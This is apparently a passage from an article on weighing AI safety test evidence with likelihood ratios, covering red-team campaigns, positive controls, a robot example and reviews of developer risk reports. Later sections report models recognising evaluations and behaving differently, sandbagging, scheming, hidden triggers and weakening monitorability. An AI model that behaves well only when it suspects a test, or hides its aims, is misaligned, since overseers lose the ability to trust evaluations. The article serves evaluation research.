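Suppose elevated risk means one failure in 1,000 prompts and acceptable risk means half that rate. After 520 prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio of elevated to acceptable risk is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. A tester who began with a 20% probability that the risk was elevated should lower it only to about 16%.

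If one of the 520 prompts fails, that prompt contributes *q*₁/*q*₀ instead, which is 2 here. The table shows both outcomes for different rates, with the acceptable rate always set at half the elevated rate.

| Elevated failure rate | Ratio after 520 prompts, no failures | Ratio after 520 prompts, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
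| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If a model with elevated risk fails on 1 in 100 prompts, it should fail about five times in 520, so a run with no failures cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nearly 14. Even one failure favours acceptable risk, because elevated risk would usually produce more. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean run is expected under both hypotheses, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of elevated risk. Kaur calculates that the two outcomes are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000, with the clean run stronger above that rate and the single failure stronger below it.

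These ratios concern how often the model fails. Whether any input makes it fail is a separate question, which a single reproducible failure settles. Kaur warns against comparing a failure's weight as evidence that failures exist with a clean run's weight as evidence about their rate, because that makes the failure look far more informative about the rate than it is.

### What a clean run can support

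Kaur calls the largest factor by which any result can move the odds within a given budget its *evidential ceiling*. If a tester can run 100,000 prompts, finding no unsafe behavior can't halve the odds of elevated risk when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Relabelling or averaging the results can't raise the ceiling. Using a judge that also counts borderline answers can raise it by increasing the measured rate, but the claim then covers borderline answers too.

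The table shows how many clean prompts are needed to cut the odds by a given factor, again with the acceptable risk set to half the elevated rate.

| Reduction in the odds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A tester can report an upper confidence bound with any number of prompts. Kaur would also let a developer who used 520 prompts claim a tenfold reduction for a harm with an elevated rate of 1 in 100. If the elevated rate were 1 in 10,000, the developer could report only the upper bound of 1 in 174.

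If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds of elevated risk are below 1 to *L*. With *L* = 100 and even prior odds, the evidence must reduce the odds a hundredfold.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that drop is 23%.

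### When an adversarial campaign fails

The same formula applies to a failed red-team campaign, with the whole campaign counted as one trial. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of models with acceptable risk. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the failure rates on random prompts were 1 in 1,000 for elevated risk and 0.5 in 1,000 for acceptable risk, a random run would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give the same ratio.

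If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds, the ratio is 1 and its failure is no evidence. Kaur therefore argues that we should judge a campaign by its *discrimination*, meaning how much more often it succeeds against risky models than against acceptable ones, and not by its attack success rate.

An expert who sends 100 messages, each a response to the last reply, has run only one trial, because all 100 will probably fail if the expert's general approach doesn't suit the model. Each additional trial has to start over, with a different operator or random seed and no information shared between trials. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

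To measure *q*₁, the tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the unsafe behaviour. Developers often build such models, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often their campaigns succeed against them. A few control runs give only a rough estimate of *q*₁. If nine of ten campaigns succeed, the 95% lower bound on *q*₁ is only 61%. With *q*₀ at 10%, the ratio is 0.44 at that bound, compared with 0.11 at the observed rate of 90%.

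The control also has to resemble the model under test, since the gradient search worked on Gemma but not on Qwen. Auditing games can test the methods themselves. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used one to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberately performing poorly on a test).

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to assess the network that steers a warehouse robot. The robot behaves unsafely if it drives towards a person its sensors have detected. Elevated risk means it does this in one in 1,000 random scenes, and acceptable risk means one in a million. One of the company's last five networks had elevated risk, so the tester starts with odds of 1 to 4 of elevated risk.

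The tester runs 1,000 random scenes in a simulator and sees no failures. The ratio is (0.999/0.999999)^1000, or 0.37.

Two teams then search for dangerous scenes, each using its own software and up to 200 simulations, but neither finds one. In earlier tests, such searches succeeded on 90% of the networks with elevated risk and 10% of the others.

Finally, a verifier proves that the network never acts unsafely at speeds below half a metre per second. The tester estimates that the verifier would have found an unsafe input at these speeds in 50% of networks with elevated risk and 10% of the others, so the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56.

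| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of elevated risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1,000 random scenes | 0.37 | 1 to 11 | 8.4% |
| One failed campaign | 0.11 | 1 to 98 | 1.0% |
| Another failed campaign | 0.11 | 1 to 880 | 0.11% |
| Proof for low speeds | 0.56 | 1 to 1,600 | 0.06% |

The proof has little effect here because it is included in the ratio only as indirect evidence about the rest of the network. At low speeds, the proof is conclusive whatever the odds are.

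Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, propose that each assessment should end with a short statement naming the exact product, the evidence, the claim, its conditions and what remains unestablished. For the robot, the tester might write:

"We compared two possible failure rates for steering network 3.1 in the warehouse simulator, one scene in 1,000 and one in a million. Evidence from 1,000 random scenes, two independent searches and a proof for speeds below 0.5 metres per second reduced the probability of the higher rate from 20% to about 0.06%. This assumes that such searches and proofs work as well on this network as on earlier ones. The evidence does not rule out unsafe scenes or show how the robot behaves outside the simulator."

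The final probability depends heavily on the tester's assumptions. The table shows the result for other starting probabilities and other values of *q*₀ for the two campaigns.

| Starting probability | *q*₀ = 10% | *q*₀ = 50% | *q*₀ = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06% | 0.20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 0.81% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 45% |

Raising *q*₀ from 10% to 85% has the same effect as raising the starting probability from 20% to 90%. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the company should release the robot in only four of the nine cases.

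### Objections to the method

The ratio depends on which hypotheses the testers choose, and a critic could say those are made up. After 520 clean prompts, the ratio for an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.77 if the acceptable rate is half that, but 0.59 if it is practically zero. Testers can address this by choosing the hypotheses before the test and reporting the ratio for more than one pair. They can also report the upper confidence bound, which doesn't require hypotheses. For the robot, that bound is 0.3% of simulated scenes.

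Leaving out a hypothesis does more damage. Suppose the tester also gives a 1% chance to a hidden trigger that no search could find, so the robot would behave acceptably in every test. After all the evidence, the chance of ordinary elevated risk is still 0.06%, but the chance of a hidden trigger has risen slightly to 1.2%. The tester would need other evidence about the trigger, such as a check on who trained the network and how.

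*q*₀ is also hard to measure, because doing so requires models known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound, since this can only make the evidence look weaker. The exact value matters little when *q*₀ is low. With *q*₁ at 90%, the ratio is 0.10 when *q*₀ is zero and 0.11 when it is 10%. The tester mainly needs to rule out a high *q*₀. If *q*₀ were 85%, two failed campaigns would be unlikely under either hypothesis, with a probability of 1% or about 2%, so the tester should check whether the campaigns worked properly.

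The objection that most often matters in practice is that the sources are dependent. If both robot campaigns miss the same 10% of risky networks because both teams use the same simulator, the second campaign adds no evidence. The final probability would then be 0.57%, about nine times higher than if the campaigns were independent. A judge that misses a kind of failure would weaken the evidence from both the random run and the campaigns.

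*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to apply likelihood ratios to a real safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, the covert pursuit of their own aims. Two reviewers weighed the evidence using likelihood ratios and found this valuable because it made them examine each item from several angles. They left the numbers out of their main text because the probabilities were highly subjective and the items overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment, which no formula for combining results could settle.

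They concluded that the evidence gave "moderate confirmation" to a narrow claim about the behaviours the tests measured. This seems a reasonable way to use the method when the inputs are guesses. A table like the one for the robot shows which guesses matter, and the final claim can then be narrowed accordingly.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Advanced language models often recognise tests, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

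AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audits used tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts an automated judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) points out that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

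Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings when acting as coding agents, and compared the results with similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

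A model's belief about what the test measured mattered more than whether it recognised a test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference in an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, so the test was still useful for ranking models.

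A clean result is least informative when a model behaves well only if it recognises a test. Suppose half of all models with elevated risk recognise every test and then behave like acceptable ones. A campaign succeeds against these models 10% of the time and against the other risky models 90% of the time, so *q*₁ is 50% overall. One failed campaign then gives a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, instead of the 0.11 it would give if none of the risky models recognised tests. After two failed campaigns the ratio is 0.51, and further failures can't bring it below 0.5. A positive control that doesn't recognise tests would hide this problem, because it would give a *q*₁ of 90%.

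Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise. This was partly why Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, but OpenAI notes that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal the test. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. If models' reasoning becomes less informative, testers will find it harder to tell how much to discount a test that finds no unsafe behaviour.

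### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines many kinds of evidence into one rating of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

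One step in Anthropic's argument is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. It cites four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the training processes it actually used, and its tests of the finished models. Based on each line alone, it rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining these ratings into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four lines are fairly independent, but much less so if one cause, such as a model recognising tests, could distort several of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

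Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Kaur's terms, they doubted that *q*₁ was high. If they are right, the clean results should move the odds only slightly, and a more capable model would remove the main reason for the low rating.

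Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

### What a report should state

Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. None gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on each other. Kaur's template would fix this mostly with figures that developers already have. For each kind of harm, a report should state:

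- the harm, who might cause it and how, and whether the test was a fixed set of prompts or an adaptive campaign
- what counts as one trial, the number of independent trials and the number of failures, counted in the same unit
- how many answers the tester sampled per prompt and how strongly the outcomes of related prompts were correlated
- the exact upper confidence bound, and a second bound that allows for that correlation
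- *q*₁, with the positive control used to measure it, and *q*₀ or an upper bound on it
- the likelihood ratio, the prior odds and the relative costs of an unsafe release and a delay
- how closely the test inputs resemble each kind of real use, including deliberate attacks
- the strongest claim that these figures support
- whether the failure rate may be too low for any affordable test to detect and, if so, what other evidence the developer relies on
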